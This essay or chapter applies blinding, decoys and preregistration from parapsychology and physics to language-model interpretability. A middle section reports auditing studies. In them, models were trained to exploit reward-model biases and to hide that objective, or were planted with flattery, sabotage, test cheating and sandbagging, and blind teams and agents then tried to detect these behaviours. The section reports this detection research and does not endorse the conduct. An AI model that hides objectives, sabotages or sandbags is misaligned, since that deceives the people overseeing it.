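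A century later, psychical researchers needed blinding to rule out ordinary ways of knowing the answer. In 1884 the French physiologist Charles Richet had people guess playing cards that he drew at random. In work published in 1917, the Stanford psychologist John Coover let chance decide whether the experimenter would look at each card before a student guessed it. The students did not know when the experimenter had looked, and they did about equally well either way. Wiseman and Watt (2026) note in *Study preregistration* that parapsychologists helped to pioneer both randomisation and blind procedures.

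### One target and three decoys

Guessing a card is easy to score, but a free description of a picture is not. "Something bright, with water" fits a great many pictures, and nobody knows how often such a description would fit by luck. Parapsychologists solved this with decoys:

1. Experimenters sort pictures into sets of four that look as different from one another as possible.
2. A random number generator picks one set, and one picture in it as the target.
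3. A sender looks at the target while a receiver in another room describes whatever comes to mind.
4. Somebody who does not know the target gives the judge all four pictures in random order. The judge may be the receiver or a third person.
5. The judge picks the picture that best fits the description, and only then learns which one was the target.

Let $q_j$ be the probability that the judge picks picture $j$, for whatever reason. If there is no telepathy and no leak, her choice is independent of the target, and each picture is the target with probability 1/4. The probability of a hit is then

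$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} q_j \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$$

A judge who loves seascapes may pick one whenever she can, but it will be the target only a quarter of the time.

In *Controls*, Radin replies to a sceptic who thought this design lacked a control group. She wanted some receivers to judge a set without the target, so that researchers could compare the two hit rates. Radin answered that the three decoys are already the control, and that her version would need more data. He is right that choosing targets at random controls for people's preferences. But the 25 per cent chance rate, like the 20 per cent for cards, holds only if nothing leaks to the receiver about which picture is the target. In some early ganzfeld experiments, the receiver judged the same print that the sender had handled, so a crease or fingerprint could have marked it as the target.

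The sceptic's control would not have exposed this leak. A set without the target contains no handled print, so the hit rate would have dropped to 25 per cent, as it also would if telepathy were real. The remedy was to give the judge a duplicate set.

### Forty latents, four descriptions each

The same design works for latents. Suppose a researcher has written descriptions of 40 latents. For each one, a script collects new passages, marks where the latent is active, and lists the researcher's description and three decoys in random order. A judge who has never seen the latent picks the description that fits best.

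By chance the judge should get $40 \times \tfrac14 = 10$ right. The probability of 16 or more by luck is

$$P(X \ge 16) = \sum_{k=16}^{40} \binom{40}{k} \left(\tfrac14\right)^k \left(\tfrac34\right)^{40-k} \approx 0.026$$

The probability of getting 15 or more right by chance is 0.054, so the judge needs at least 16 for a significant result at the 5 per cent level. If the descriptions are good enough for her to pick the right one half the time, she will reach 16 in about 92 per cent of such tests.

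A score of 16 is still a low threshold. A judge who recognised eight latents and guessed the other 32 would score $8 + 8 = 16$ on average, so about half of her hits would be luck, and the total would not show which half. The calculation also assumes that her judgements are independent. If she matched latents to descriptions in sets of four, using each description once, correct matches would tend to occur together, and she would score 16 or more by luck about 5 per cent of the time.

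The decoys determine what a good score means. If the decoys for "legal language" are "Hebrew text", "DNA sequences" and "cooking", the judge will pick "legal language" even for a latent that responds to formal prose in general. If the decoys are "formal prose", "business letters" and "the word 'shall'", a correct choice is much better evidence for the label. Parapsychologists make their decoys as different as possible because any match above chance would be remarkable. Interpretability researchers should make theirs as similar as possible, since nobody doubts that a latent responds to something.

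### How blind is auto-interpretability scoring?

Auto-interpretability scoring is already a form of blind judging, because the second language model has to predict a latent's activity without seeing it. Detection scoring has a known chance rate, like the test with four descriptions.

The steps before and after the scoring are not blind. The researcher asks the first model to describe the passages on which the latent is most active, so it will write a description whether or not the passages have anything in common. She sees the scores while choosing the prompt, the text and the scoring model, and later decides which latents to show readers. If she was looking for legal language, she may also stop at the first latent that seems to fit.

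She could instead ask a colleague who has never heard of her hypothesis to label the latent. If he writes "contracts and statutes" unprompted, that is better evidence than his agreement with a label he has already seen. But blind labellers can all make the same mistake. Anyone shown the top sentences for the BERT neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied would probably have written "song titles", because that dataset did contain the theme.

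A stricter test mixes real latents with fakes. A script could take 40 latents from the trained network and 40 from a network with random weights and remove identifying information, and the judge would then try to tell which are which. The script could also make fakes by randomly reassigning real latents' activity among passages, which preserves how often each latent is active but breaks its link with the text. Shuffled latents test whether the judge sees themes in arbitrary collections of passages. Random-network latents are harder to spot, because their passages may really share a word. If the judge does no better than chance, a latent's apparent meaning is no evidence that the network learned it.

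*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) removes the description altogether. The judge sees five short texts, four of which activate a latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose judged 105 latents themselves, in random order, and averaged 64 per cent. On texts that activated the latents most strongly, they reached 78 per cent. About one latent in seven scored below 30 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can probably do most of this judging.

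The intruder test may also leak the answer. Paulo and Belrose highlighted the words that activated the latent, and a similar number of random words in the intruder. Some latents are active on several neighbouring words, so a judge could sometimes find the intruder by its scattered highlights without understanding the text. The intruders can also be too easy to reject, like the random passages in detection scoring, because they are ordinary texts that activate other latents.

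### Hiding the result from the analyst

Blinding the analyst is harder because she has to work with the data. Physicists manage it by letting her see a result that is wrong by a secret amount. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured how fast muons, heavy relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a frequency that they kept secret. The analysts therefore saw

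$$R_{\text{shown}} = (1 + \delta)\,R$$

where $R$ is the true value and $\delta$ was unknown to them. They could still compare parts of the data and hunt for errors. But they could not tell whether a correction moved the result towards an earlier measurement or a theoretical prediction, so they had no reason to stop hunting when they reached a welcome answer. In 2021, after agreeing to freeze the analysis, they learned the clock's frequency and calculated the real result.

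An interpretability researcher could do something similar when searching for a circuit. A script would give the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small random codes, so she could not see whether the circuit included the name-mover heads she expected. She would choose the metric, the replacement activations and the cutoff on other grounds, such as how stable the circuit is across samples. Then she would freeze these choices, restore the heads' original labels and report whatever came out. Somebody else should keep the key, because she could run the unscrambled analysis in minutes.

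This would stop her from choosing between the sum and the median based on which gives the expected heads. She would still not know which one is right, and a frozen analysis can contain an unnoticed error.

Physicists have also tested themselves with secret signals. The LIGO and Virgo detectors measure changes in the distance between mirrors to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. In September 2010 a few authorised people moved the mirrors to imitate the waves from a distant collision. The other scientists knew that such a blind injection might happen, but not when. They found the signal, estimated that noise would produce one like it less than once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

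The injection tested every step from the mirrors to the finished paper, including the scientists' judgement. It showed that they could find a signal of that strength. It was little help in estimating how often they would announce a signal that wasn't there, because that estimate requires data with no signal in them.

### A search for a planted objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test, which they called a blind auditing game, on a language model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that they taught a version of Claude about 52 fictional biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They trained Claude to exploit such biases instead of doing what people wanted, and then to hide this objective when asked.

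Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

Using SAEs, the teams found latents that were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even on innocent questions. They also had the model write the user's next message, which sometimes revealed the objective because the model had been trained to keep it secret only in its own replies. Searching the training data also helped. When Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later repeated the game with AI agents in place of people, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

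The game is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective without knowing it beforehand. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the three winning teams had the training data as well as the weights. There were also only four teams, so if one was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The game also didn't include a model without a planted objective, so it couldn't measure how often teams would find one that nobody had planted.

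*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SAE in the original game had been trained partly on the documents that taught the model about the biases, an advantage that an auditor of an ordinary model might lack. In their replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and used a standard SAE. Among the 20 most active latents at a chosen token, they found one that was active where the model exploited a bias, for instance by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places.

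But Sheshadri and colleagues knew the biases when they looked. In the original Llama, the same latent was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so a blind auditor might have labelled it "technical content" and moved on. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the latent would have helped a team that did not know the biases.

### Replaying the game with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how much a tool helps. Anthropic's agent found the planted objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. They had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high.

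*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most effective additional tool used a second language model to write varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. This raised the success rate to 58 per cent without examining the target's internals. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Steering the activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models produced false confessions.

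SAEs did help in one case. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an SAE. Luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred comparisons, but Sheshadri and colleagues could pick the example from 56 models. Several other tools did better on the same model.

These results depend on the agent as well as the tool. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE surfaced latents about the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have used the clue, so the low scores do not show that the latents were meaningless.

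The agent could also make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any one of them was right. Wrong guesses were not penalized, which makes the test a poor guard against apophenia. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* by mixing three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not trained to hide it, with two benign ones. By reading transcripts that an automated agent had collected, a human auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. Random guessing would achieve this once in 32 attempts, or once in ten if the guesser knew that there were three saboteurs.

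The benign models were a demanding control because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. Detection was harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where the models concealed more. A blind team could not reliably distinguish benign decoys from models that hid their abilities.

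Planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can depend heavily on how the behaviour was trained in, and that a tool that helps with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. In *AuditBench*, tools for examining the model's internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with stronger training in secrecy.

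### Interpreters that already know the answer

An agent that forgets the previous game may still have read the answer during its training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the parts of six published circuits, including the one for "Mary and John". The agent designed and ran its own experiments, and GPT-5 then compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human experts.

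The researchers then asked Claude to say, without running any experiments, what it knew about the "Mary and John" circuit. It listed the heads by number and gave their roles. Its earlier work had not made this knowledge obvious. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, it mostly avoided the published terms, and its explanations contained mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

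To find out whether the agent was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence. They replaced each experimental result $r$ with

$$(1 - \alpha)\,r + \alpha\,r_{\text{shuffled}}$$

so that at $\alpha = 0$ the agent saw the real results and at $\alpha = 1$ only shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly fell until $\alpha$ passed 0.7, and then it dropped sharply. An agent reciting from memory would have done equally well with shuffled results, so memory cannot be the whole explanation. But the agent may have needed only a faint trace of the real pattern to recall the rest. Repeating the test on an unpublished circuit would help to settle this. If accuracy fell at a much lower $\alpha$ there, memory had probably been filling the gaps.

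Claude could also guess a plausible mechanism for a less famous circuit from the task alone. For one task the judge had only two published roles to choose from, so even a random explanation would be right about half the time. Published answers can be wrong too. Earlier researchers described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts it paid most attention to that token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that ignored the literature and described this head accurately would lose marks.

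Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs neither a judge nor a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. If an explanation groups heads correctly, swaps within a group should change the output less than swaps between groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping for "Mary and John" in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. The measure checks only the grouping, so a set of interchangeable heads could still have the wrong description.

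Another way to restore blinding is to use circuits that few people have written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the 86 networks in *InterpBench*, leaving out the two for the "Mary and John" task because agents might remember the answer. Their agent had to explain 163 components whose roles the researchers knew. It formed and tested its hypotheses before it saw the list of five possible roles, so the list could not influence its hypotheses. Language models graded the explanations, and two people checked the grading by rating a sample without knowing which model had written each explanation.

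The best of four language models chose the right role for 79 per cent of the components. An agent that always chose the most common role would have scored 44 per cent, because 72 of the 163 components had that role. When the agents had to describe what each component did in its task, the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis but failed to test it properly because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty.

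Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent explained eight of the ten components correctly. But other researchers had described that circuit in 2025, so their description may have been in Claude's training data.

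## Preregistration: fixing the test before seeing the result

The Muon g-2 physicists could not steer their analysis towards a welcome answer because the answer was hidden from them. Most researchers can see their results as they work, but they can protect themselves by preregistering. They write down their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data, and deposit the plan where they cannot quietly change it. Anyone can later compare the plan with the paper.

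The preregistered plan separates exploratory work, which generates a hypothesis, from confirmatory work, which uses fresh data to test a hypothesis the researchers fixed beforehand. Readers often cannot tell which kind of work they are reading. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes how a researcher can come across an interesting result, fit a theory to it, and present the theory as if it had come first. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher can do this without being dishonest, because hindsight can convince her that she expected the result all along.

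Preregistration can also make real effects easier to detect. If a researcher finds a latent for legal language by searching all 73,728, the Bonferroni correction will hide most modest effects. She can then register that one latent and test it on new text, with no correction needed because she is running a single test.

### Registries and registered reports

The simplest option is to post the plan in a registry, which stores a dated public copy. OSF Registries, the largest for psychologists, holds more than 100,000 plans, and usually nobody examines them closely. In a registered report, researchers instead send a journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result.

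*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that people use "preregistration" to mean either filing a plan in a registry or submitting a registered report. The difference matters because a registry accepts badly designed experiments as well as good ones. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* that reviewers of a registered report can correct mistakes in the method before anyone has spent money on the study.

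### A journal that accepted papers before the results

*Cortex* became the first psychology journal to take registered reports in 2013. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) recounts that a parapsychology journal had been doing much the same since 1976. Martin Johnson, a psychologist with a chair in parapsychology at Utrecht, proposed in 1974 that researchers write everything in their paper except the results, and begin the experiment once an editor had promised to publish the paper regardless of the outcome. He and his colleague Sybo Schouten then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology* and made this its preferred procedure. They did not want negative results to disappear, or the journal to become "a graveyard for all 'unsuccessful' studies".

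For about 17 years the journal printed both registered reports and ordinary papers, so Wiseman and colleagues could compare them. An assistant removed the front page of each paper, where a footnote identified the registered reports, and shuffled the papers. Two of the researchers then counted the formal hypotheses in each paper and how many had significant support. The 25 registered reports tested 131 hypotheses, of which 11 (8.4 per cent) had significant support. The 35 other papers tested 232, of which 66 (28.4 per cent) did. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and neither the topic nor the year of publication explained it.

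But nobody assigned the experiments to the two groups at random. Parapsychologists who chose to submit a plan may have been more careful than the rest, or less convinced that psi exists. The journal also did not keep the plans, so nobody can check whether they were followed.

### The Koestler registry

In 2012 Jim Kennedy and Caroline Watt opened a study registry at the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit. It is stricter than most. Researchers planning a confirmatory study must state their rules for excluding data, whether their tests are one-sided or two-sided, and what will count as evidence. The administrators review each plan and have asked for revisions to almost every one. Once testing starts, nobody can change or withdraw the plan.

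Wiseman and Watt compared the registry's results up to November 2025 with those of unregistered studies from the same nine journals and years. They left out any study its authors had called a pilot or exploratory. The registered studies supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6 per cent) for the unregistered ones. At least one hypothesis was supported in 14 of 42 registered experiments, compared with 59 of 93 unregistered ones.

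Again, researchers chose which group to be in. Wiseman and Watt also coded the studies themselves, even though Watt had co-founded the registry, and they don't describe any blinding like that used in the earlier comparison. They initially disagreed on about 15 per cent of the papers, mostly about how many formal hypotheses each contained. Both sets of authors described their comparisons as exploratory.

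The registry also lacked results for 15 of its 53 confirmatory studies. Eight of those had yet to report, and researchers had discontinued another five.

A more basic difficulty is that the registry includes results that never reached a journal, while the comparison group consists entirely of published papers. Suppose that 16 per cent of all tests succeed, registered or not, and that journals publish every success but only a share $s$ of the failures. The published success rate is then

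$$\frac{0.16}{0.16 + 0.84\,s}$$

This equals 46.6 per cent when $s$ is about 0.22. Publication bias could therefore explain the whole gap if parapsychologists published only about one failure in five, even if nobody had adjusted an analysis to get a better result. The comparison is still good evidence that published results are exaggerated, but it does not show how much of this comes from unpublished failures and how much from flexible analysis.

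### Why 16 per cent and not 5?

If psi does not exist, and researchers test for it honestly at the 5 per cent level, about five of 100 hypotheses should succeed. For independent tests, luck would produce 16 or more about once in 27,000 attempts. (The 11 successes in 131 from the older journal are less surprising, since luck would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time.)

The 16 successes came from 14 different experiments, so lucky experiments that each supplied several successes explain little of the result. The missing results do not explain enough of it either. If the 13 unreported or discontinued studies had each tested as many hypotheses as the rest, and all of those hypotheses had failed, the success rate would still have been about 12 per cent.

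A confound could easily produce the remainder. In a one-sided test, shifting the average result by only 0.65 standard errors raises the success rate from 5 to 16 per cent. A pack of cards that lets the subject see one symbol in twenty would cause this shift after about 42 guesses. Wiseman and Watt themselves mention sensory leakage and poor randomisation as possible problems. Fraud or departures from the researchers' plans could have the same effect.

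So could a small psychic effect, which preregistration cannot distinguish from a leak.

### Psychology and medicine

The table gives the share of positive results in several comparisons, which Wiseman and Watt and Wiseman and colleagues either made or summarise.

| Comparison | Preregistered | Others |
|---|---|---|
| *European Journal of Parapsychology* | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Koestler registry | 16% | 46.6% |
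| Psychology, first hypothesis in each paper | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, a similar comparison | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, papers from the same journal issues | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, registries only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Heart disease trials, after and before 2000 | 8% | 57% |

The last row comes from Kaplan and Irvin's study of drug and dietary supplement trials. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health began requiring researchers to preregister such trials. Much else in medicine may have changed around then, including which treatments were left to test. Other medical comparisons mostly found smaller effects in registered trials, but one found no difference.

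In psychology, the first three comparisons used registered reports, either alone or mixed with registry plans. The fourth used only registry plans and found no significant difference. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries work only when somebody checks the plans and researchers cannot hide them, which would explain why the Koestler registry seems to do better.

That may be right, but the fourth comparison also used only published papers. Once journals accept a registered report, they have to publish it even if the result is null, but they can still reject a finished paper with a registered plan as uninteresting. Registration may have made these psychologists more honest without changing which of their studies were published. Scrutiny and guaranteed publication are both plausible explanations, and we can't separate them with these figures.

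### What a plan leaves open

Researchers often depart from their plans. According to Wiseman and Watt, the main outcome in the published paper differs from the registered one in about a third of registered clinical trials. Some changes are sensible, and Besançon and colleagues call preregistration "a plan, not a prison". For example, they had registered the exact prompts they would use to have ChatGPT summarise a panel discussion, then found that they needed to add an instruction to put each speaker's name first. They reported the change so readers can judge whether it mattered.

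New hypotheses suggested by confirmatory data are still exploratory. Even a preregistered test can succeed by chance, as when Walleczek and colleagues confirmed a reversed effect once but did not find it again.

Preregistration also does nothing about a confound that the plan itself contains, such as legal passages that are all formal.

### Preregistered work on neural networks

Interpretability researchers have begun to preregister, with mixed results. The most ambitious case is probably *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026). McCann trained a tiny transformer to follow nested brackets and wrote out the algorithm it seemed to use. He set four numerical thresholds that this account had to meet, so that he could not quietly weaken the claim if the account fell short.

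The first threshold limited the gap between the network's output probabilities and those the account predicted. The gap was 1.74 times the limit, which McCann reports as a near miss. The account met the other three thresholds, but he warns that these passes are trivial.

McCann had planned to build the account as a separate network, but the software was unavailable, so he derived it from the trained network. One threshold concerned the difference between the two sets of weights, which was now zero by construction. The other two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering a component. The planned method of prediction gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, and the correlation rose above 0.999. He explains both replacements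 openly, although the only change he lists as a departure from the plan is to the training penalty. Because the quantities being tested changed while the thresholds stayed the same, a plan has to fix how each quantity is measured as well as the threshold it must meet.

The thresholds were more useful when McCann applied the account to networks trained from other random seeds. Its predictions for these networks correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. This led him to a new hypothesis, that such networks hold much the same information in rotated coordinates. He tried it on nine versions of Pythia-70M. An SAE trained on one version failed badly on the others, but explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance once he fitted a rotation between the versions.

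In the tiny transformer, the rotated activations scored 0.976 to 0.990, but random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. The SAE's strong scores on fresh networks may therefore require little more than the right overall statistics. Preregistration would not have revealed this without the random noise as a sham control.

*Before the Choice*, a 2026 probe study, shows how a plan set in advance can stop a researcher from choosing a flattering comparison. The probe had to pick the right one of six candidates in both halves of a paired problem. It succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, while guessing would succeed about 2.8 per cent of the time. The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, and it beat only one, which had scored zero. Without the plan, a researcher could have chosen that baseline afterwards and reported that the probe beat the baseline.

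Some researchers have registered predictions that turned out badly wrong, and said so. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. Before running any experiments, he recorded a predicted accuracy range for each of 12 tasks. He expected the vectors to make a model capitalise words with at most 5 per cent accuracy, but on the Llama and Gemma models they reached between 41 and 87 per cent. He also expected steering with the vectors to fail wherever he could not read the answer from the model's intermediate layers, but in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model it worked anyway.

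The ranges did not fix which layer or steering strength to use. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and several steering strengths, and the best of many attempts is partly due to luck. Luck could not explain the difference between 5 and 87 per cent, but it might explain some of the smaller surprises.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied small language models that learn during training to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", and later lose the rule. They reported all 42 of their registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and eight could not be scored. They had decided beforehand what would make a test invalid, for example if editing the training text also damaged unrelated abilities. One such edit appeared to confirm their prediction, but they still left it unscored.

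Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, labels each analysis as registered, fixed after registration but before it ran, or unregistered. He also registered a minimum size for many of the effects, such as a change of 0.15 in a correlation. Interpretability researchers need such minimums because a test of whether an effect differs from zero is too easy to pass. But Hollowell discloses that he settled some details of the grading only after he had each model's measurements. He had registered a prediction that the main direction would account for a larger share of emotion-related variance in larger models, but it accounted for a smaller share.

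Another useful habit is to attach a probability to each prediction. *Reading the Gate*, a 2026 study of merged models, lists 14 predictions with the confidence its authors had in each, of which seven held, four failed and three were split. With probabilities, one can score the forecaster. If $p_i$ is the probability given to prediction $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it came true and 0 if not, the Brier score is

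$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Saying 50 per cent every time earns a score of 0.25, and lower is better. A researcher who can't beat that is probably getting little insight into the network from her explanations. She can also ask colleagues for their probabilities before showing them a result, which makes it harder for them to say afterwards that it was obvious.

These individual cases cannot show how much preregistration lowers the rate of false findings in interpretability. Several also depend on the researchers' own records. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a 2026 study with a registry of 137 entries, reports that for two predictions, the registration, the result and the score first appear in the same saved version of the project's files, so nobody can tell which came first. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition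 points of collective truth-finding*, another 2026 study, "pre-registered" means that the authors stored dated files and their digital fingerprints in their own repository. A public registry is free and would provide better evidence of the date.

### Plans written after a secret trial run

Even a trustworthy date does not show that the researcher didn't already know the result. The economist John Horton and his colleagues doubted that preregistration was worthwhile for experiments on language models. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the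 version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

This shows why researchers need some restraint, but preregistration may not provide it, since someone could run all 2,430 versions and then register the best. Vaccaro proposes that researchers declare how many prompts and models they have tried and confirm that they have not begun to collect data. Dishonest people can lie, as she concedes, but honest people can still use the rule. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of a protein-structure model, discloses that its choice of latents was not the first design and that an earlier comparison had found no difference. Readers who know this will want to see the result replicated on new latents.

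Fresh data are a better answer than a promise. Suppose a claim is false and each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. A researcher who secretly tries $k$ independent sets of prompts, then registers the set that worked, will succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 64 per cent for 20 sets. If she instead has to use prompts that she could not have tried, her chance is back to 5 per cent, however many trials she ran before. Secret trials on other prompts do no harm. They are ordinary exploration, and if they taught her something true, she deserves to pass.

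Anyone can run a public model on any existing prompt, so holding out a set of prompts works only if somebody else keeps them or if they don't exist yet. The plan could specify news stories from the following week, or use next Saturday's lottery numbers as the seed for a program that generates the sentences. Either would take little effort, but neither would protect against a flaw shared by all the prompts, like the song titles in BERT. The plan should therefore also call for different kinds of text.

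New random seeds test whether a finding is a quirk of one training run. Li and Sreedhar trained models from three extra seeds and are deliberately not looking at the results until a later replication. Readers have to trust that they haven't looked, which wouldn't be necessary if the seeds were drawn after registration. Claims about a particular latent are harder to test with new seeds, because a new SAE has no latent with the same number and meaning. Researchers therefore have to specify in the plan how they will find its counterpart. In McCann's Pythia networks, more than 99 per cent of the latents' directions in the middle layers had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, yet the SAEs failed when applied to one another's networks. A researcher who was free to choose the matching rule afterwards could have reported either agreement or failure.

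An unreleased model is the hardest to test secretly before preregistering a prediction, but it suits only general claims. Wang and colleagues described name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, and failing to find them in next year's model would not refute that work. A claim about language models in general should hold in the new model too. Li and Sreedhar predicted that their rule would collapse more deeply in smaller models, and in five sizes of Pythia it broadly did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Their predictions of exact magnitudes were less accurate. The Pythia models were already public, though, so this test also relies on the authors' records.

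### A sample preregistration

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a latent's description as a hypothesis to test on new examples that fit it and on "hard negatives", which resemble those examples but do not fit the description. A plan for the claim about legal language could look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Latent 5,120 of a named SAE, on a named version of a model, responds to text about law in any style. The plan does not test whether the model uses the latent. |
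| History | The researcher searched all 73,728 latents on 2,000 passages, read examples for 30 of them, and tried three cutoffs for activity. |
| Materials | 100 informal posts about legal problems, 100 chemistry abstracts and 100 informal posts about cooking. All appear online in the two weeks after registration, and a script cuts each to 150 words. None contains "shall". |
| Blinding | Two people who have not seen the latent's activity check each passage's topic and style, and replace any they disagree about. |
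| Measure | A passage counts as active if the latent exceeds 2.0 on any token. $D$ is the share of active legal posts minus the share in whichever other group is more active. |
| Prediction | $D$ will be about 0.6. |
| Threshold | $D$ must be at least 0.5. It must also be at least 0.2 higher than for the best latent in an SAE with a frozen random decoder, which the researcher selects by the same search before the test. |
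| Failure | If $D$ misses either threshold, the label "legal language" has failed. The researcher publishes the result, and any narrower label needs a new plan and new text. |
| Changes | The researcher adds a dated note to the plan for every change and reports it in the paper. |

The second threshold is there because Korznikov and colleagues found that searching enough random directions will usually turn up a passable one. If the claim were that the model had learned the concept in training, a test against a network with random weights could replace this threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this kind of test.

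With 100 passages in each group, the first threshold separates good labels from mediocre ones fairly well. If the latent is truly active on 80 per cent of legal posts and 20 per cent of each of the other groups, $D$ will reach 0.5 more than nine times in ten. If the true figures are 70 and 30 per cent, $D$ will reach 0.5 only about one time in fifty. A latent for formal prose should give a negative $D$, because it would be active on the chemistry abstracts and not on the legal posts.

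The failure entry stops the researcher from relabeling the latent "formal legal language" after it fails to activate on the informal posts. The new label might well be a better description, but she would have got it from the same data that refuted the first one.

This plan still has a flaw. People who post about legal problems are usually complaining, and people who post about cooking usually aren't, so a latent that tracks complaints would also pass the test. A registry that doesn't review plans would accept this one unchanged, but a reviewer of a registered report might ask her to replace the cooking posts with angry restaurant reviews.

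## Adversarial collaboration: designing the test with someone who expects the opposite

In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results design one study together, agree beforehand what each possible result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. Someone who already suspects that the latent tracks complaints would help write the plan, because she is the person most likely to notice if it fails to separate legal language from complaining.

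Peer reviewers criticise a study, but they rarely have a stake in the result, and they do not have to accept it. A critic who replicates a study alone has a stake, but the original researcher can then blame the critic's version, as Bem's team did when they attributed the failed replications to slow, deliberate tasks. Red-teamers try to make a system fail, and if it survives they can still say that a better attack would have worked. In an adversarial collaboration, the critic approves the method in advance, so she can't easily reject the result because of a flaw she could have raised earlier. But both sides can miss the same flaw, and a joint study can still produce a misleading result by chance.

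### The ganzfeld dispute

Parapsychologists came close to this kind of collaboration in their longest argument with a sceptic, over the ganzfeld (German for "whole field") experiments. The receiver lies back under a red light with half a table-tennis ball over each eye and listens to a steady hiss through headphones. With so little to see or hear, most people begin to notice drifting images. Psi Encyclopedia's *Ganzfeld ESP* explains that parapsychologists wanted to evoke, under controlled conditions, the kind of imagery found in spontaneous psychic experiences. The receiver scores a hit by picking the sender's picture out of four, which happens 25 per cent of the time by chance.

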